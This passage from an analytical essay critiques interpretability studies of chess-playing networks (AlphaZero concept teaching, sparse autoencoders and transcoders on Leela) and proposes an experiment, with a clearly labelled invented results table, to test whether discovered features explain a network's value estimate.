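The study had no control group, a limitation that neither version mentions and that more participants would not fix. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the two rounds, so differences in difficulty should add noise, not a consistent improvement. But the players could have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts. By the second round, they had spent about three hours on unusual positions and had seen the kind of moves AlphaZero plays.

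How the puzzles were selected makes this a serious problem. The researchers kept only positions where the final network and a slightly weaker version, itself a very strong player, preferred different moves. A player who noticed that the obvious move was often wrong could score better in the second round without learning any particular concept. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves routinely. That may reduce the effect, but even a modest effect could account for much of a gain of 11 puzzles.

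The experiment would have been more informative if each grandmaster had studied AlphaZero's lines for only half of their concepts and then solved new puzzles for all of them. A larger gain on the studied concepts would have been evidence of specific learning, while equal gains would have suggested a general adjustment to AlphaZero's style. The teachability filter already included a similar comparison for the student networks.

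Scoring answers by whether they match AlphaZero's choice is also a problem when the best move is a matter of taste. In one puzzle in Schut and colleagues' preprint, a grandmaster objects to a move that forces a draw at once, because other moves would also have drawn while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong.

### Sparse features in Leela's networks

Sparse autoencoders look for features without using search results or labels. They approximate a set of activations h as a combination of learned directions d, only a few of which are active at a time:

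h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sizes of the features f. Unlike the factorisation with 36 patterns, a sparse autoencoder usually learns many more features than there are activations, so each feature can specialise.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) adapted this method to pairs of lines from Leela. The autoencoder receives the activations for a starting position together with those for a later position from either a preferred line or a worse one. Extra terms in the training loss push one group of features to be the same for both lines and another group to be active for only one. The second group should therefore represent what distinguishes a good plan from a bad one.

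The autoencoder learned 2,048 features, with about 73 active at a time, and reproduced the activations with an R² of 0.81. Poupart examined two features through the positions that activated them most. One seemed to concern the safety of pieces, and the other threats by a rook. Among the less useful features, one responded mainly to the corner square a1, and another worked like a lookup table for a single line of play.

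Poupart also tested whether the features could distinguish preferred lines from worse ones. A linear classifier using the features designed for this reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.57. One using the shared features reached 0.54, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. The training method therefore barely achieved its main aim, although some features looked meaningful on the board.

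The 2026 study by Lin and colleagues decomposed the computations of Leela's BT4 network instead of its stored activations. Each of the network's 15 layers has one part that moves information between squares and another that processes each square separately. The researchers trained a sparse replacement for each part to produce nearly the same output from the same input. Each replacement has 16,384 features, for a total of about 490,000.

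They checked 21 of these features more carefully than the earlier studies had. For each one, they wrote a rule in chess terms and measured precision (how often the rule holds where the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active where the rule holds).

| Feature's apparent meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
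| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Check that will cost a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Threat of mate by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Three chess players also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two kinds of replacement feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's original units averaged 2.05.

The researchers then changed some features to test their effects. In one position, White could mate by capturing a pawn on h7, and a feature marked the squares that Black's rook defended along its rank. When they activated that feature on h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This is much better evidence of a feature's role than a few similar boards, though it comes from a single position.

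All 21 features have familiar meanings, however. Lin and colleagues argue that their method can reveal features with no human equivalent, but they could check only features for which they could write a rule, and they found many others hard to interpret. Researchers therefore end up favouring named concepts again when they choose which features to explain.

### What a new feature could add to the value estimate

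A newly discovered feature might explain part of the value estimate that known labels miss, but it could also be real and add nothing to what those labels already explain.

A concept found without human labels might affect only the choice of moves, not the value estimate. Schut and colleagues took the concepts they taught to grandmasters from the last layer shared by the move and value outputs, and from a layer used only for the move output. Concepts from the move layer can't influence the value estimate. Concepts from the shared layer could, but the researchers tested their effects only on moves. Lin and colleagues likewise measured changes in move probabilities. Two of their features track very high and very low values, but the rules for these features refer to the network's own value estimate, so using them to explain that estimate would be circular.

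A feature might also combine concepts that already have labels. Schut and colleagues say that each element of the bishop concept is familiar but using them together is new. They predicted how strongly each concept was present from all the others, and found that the bishop concept was connected to Stockfish's space term and to recapturing pieces. In another concept, which a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, AlphaZero accepted a less safe king and a missing pawn in return for space and active pieces. A surrogate model that allows interactions between labelled concepts might capture such trade-offs without new labels.

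These links don't show how much of a new concept the old ones explain. In the preprint, the full network of links contained 29% of all possible connections, even after the researchers had removed 580 of 1,371 concepts because they were almost perfectly correlated with others. With so many connections, we learn little about a new concept from its link to space. The R² for predicting each discovered concept from all the known labels would be more useful, since only the part the labels don't predict could add anything new.

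Some features may have no description that a person could apply. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is too vague to program. Even an exact rule can match a feature poorly. The rule for a check that leads to the loss of a rook or queen holds in 71.5% of the positions where the feature is active (precision), but the feature is active in only 11.6% of the positions where the rule holds (recall). The rule therefore holds about six times as often as the feature is active (0.715 ÷ 0.116), so the feature must depend on a further condition that the rule omits.

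A decomposition's accuracy also doesn't show how much of the evaluation its features explain. Poupart's R² of 0.81 measures how well the features reproduce activations, most of which may have little to do with the evaluation. The unexplained 19% of the variance could be irrelevant to the evaluation, or it could contain the information that the existing labels miss.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to add discovered features to a surrogate model as new labels and measure how much more of the network's evaluation the model explains. The studies by Schut and colleagues, Poupart, and Lin and colleagues don't report this test, and neither does the matrix factorisation work on AlphaZero. Outside researchers could run the test on Leela, and Lin and colleagues have released their code.

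The baseline should be a flexible model that predicts the network's evaluation from all the known labels and the scores from a shallow search. Otherwise, a feature for queen exchanges would get credit for tactics that any chess program can find, and a combination of known concepts would look like a new one.

Researchers then have to reduce each feature to a single number per position. Lin and colleagues' features have a separate activation on each square, so the number could be the total or the maximum. For Schut and colleagues' concepts, it could be v·z for the current position. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues instead measured how strongly a concept was present over the whole line that the search preferred. Using that measure here would bring the results of the search into the label.

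Researchers would need separate games for choosing the features, fitting the surrogate model and testing it, because some of the best 50 of 490,000 features would have predicted the value well by luck.

The choice of controls matters even more, because almost any set of directions from a network's late layers will help to predict its value estimate. Those layers contain most of what the network needs to compute it. Random directions from the same layer would show how much of the gain comes from this alone. Features from an untrained network with the same design, found through the same discovery process, would show how much comes from having extra descriptions of the board.

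In the following invented results, the starting model explains 0.80 of the variance, and each row adds 50 labels to it.

| Labels added | Share explained |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Random functions of the board | 0.81 |
| Features from an untrained network | 0.82 |
| Random directions from the trained network | 0.88 |
| Discovered features | 0.91 |
| Rules that people wrote to describe the discovered features | 0.84 |

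The discovered features account for only 0.03 more of the missing 0.20 than random directions from the same network do. They seem to account for more than half of it in total, but most of that gain doesn't depend on having found these particular features.

The last row matters most for human understanding. A feature's activation can only be computed by running the network, so using it as a label explains one part of the network with another. A written rule can be applied to the board without the network, like Stockfish's mobility term. In this example, the rules raise the share by 0.04, compared with 0.01 for arbitrary functions of the board. The 0.07 difference between the rules and the features would be information that researchers had located in the network but not yet put into words.

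The residual could still contain unlabelled concepts even if well-chosen features barely beat the controls. The method might have missed features spread over many directions, or the researchers might have added too few. Repeating the test with 100, 500 and 5,000 features would show whether the gap between the chosen features and the controls keeps growing. A gap that appeared only with thousands of features would suggest that the rest of the evaluation consists of many small regularities, which would be hard to teach even if each one had a name.
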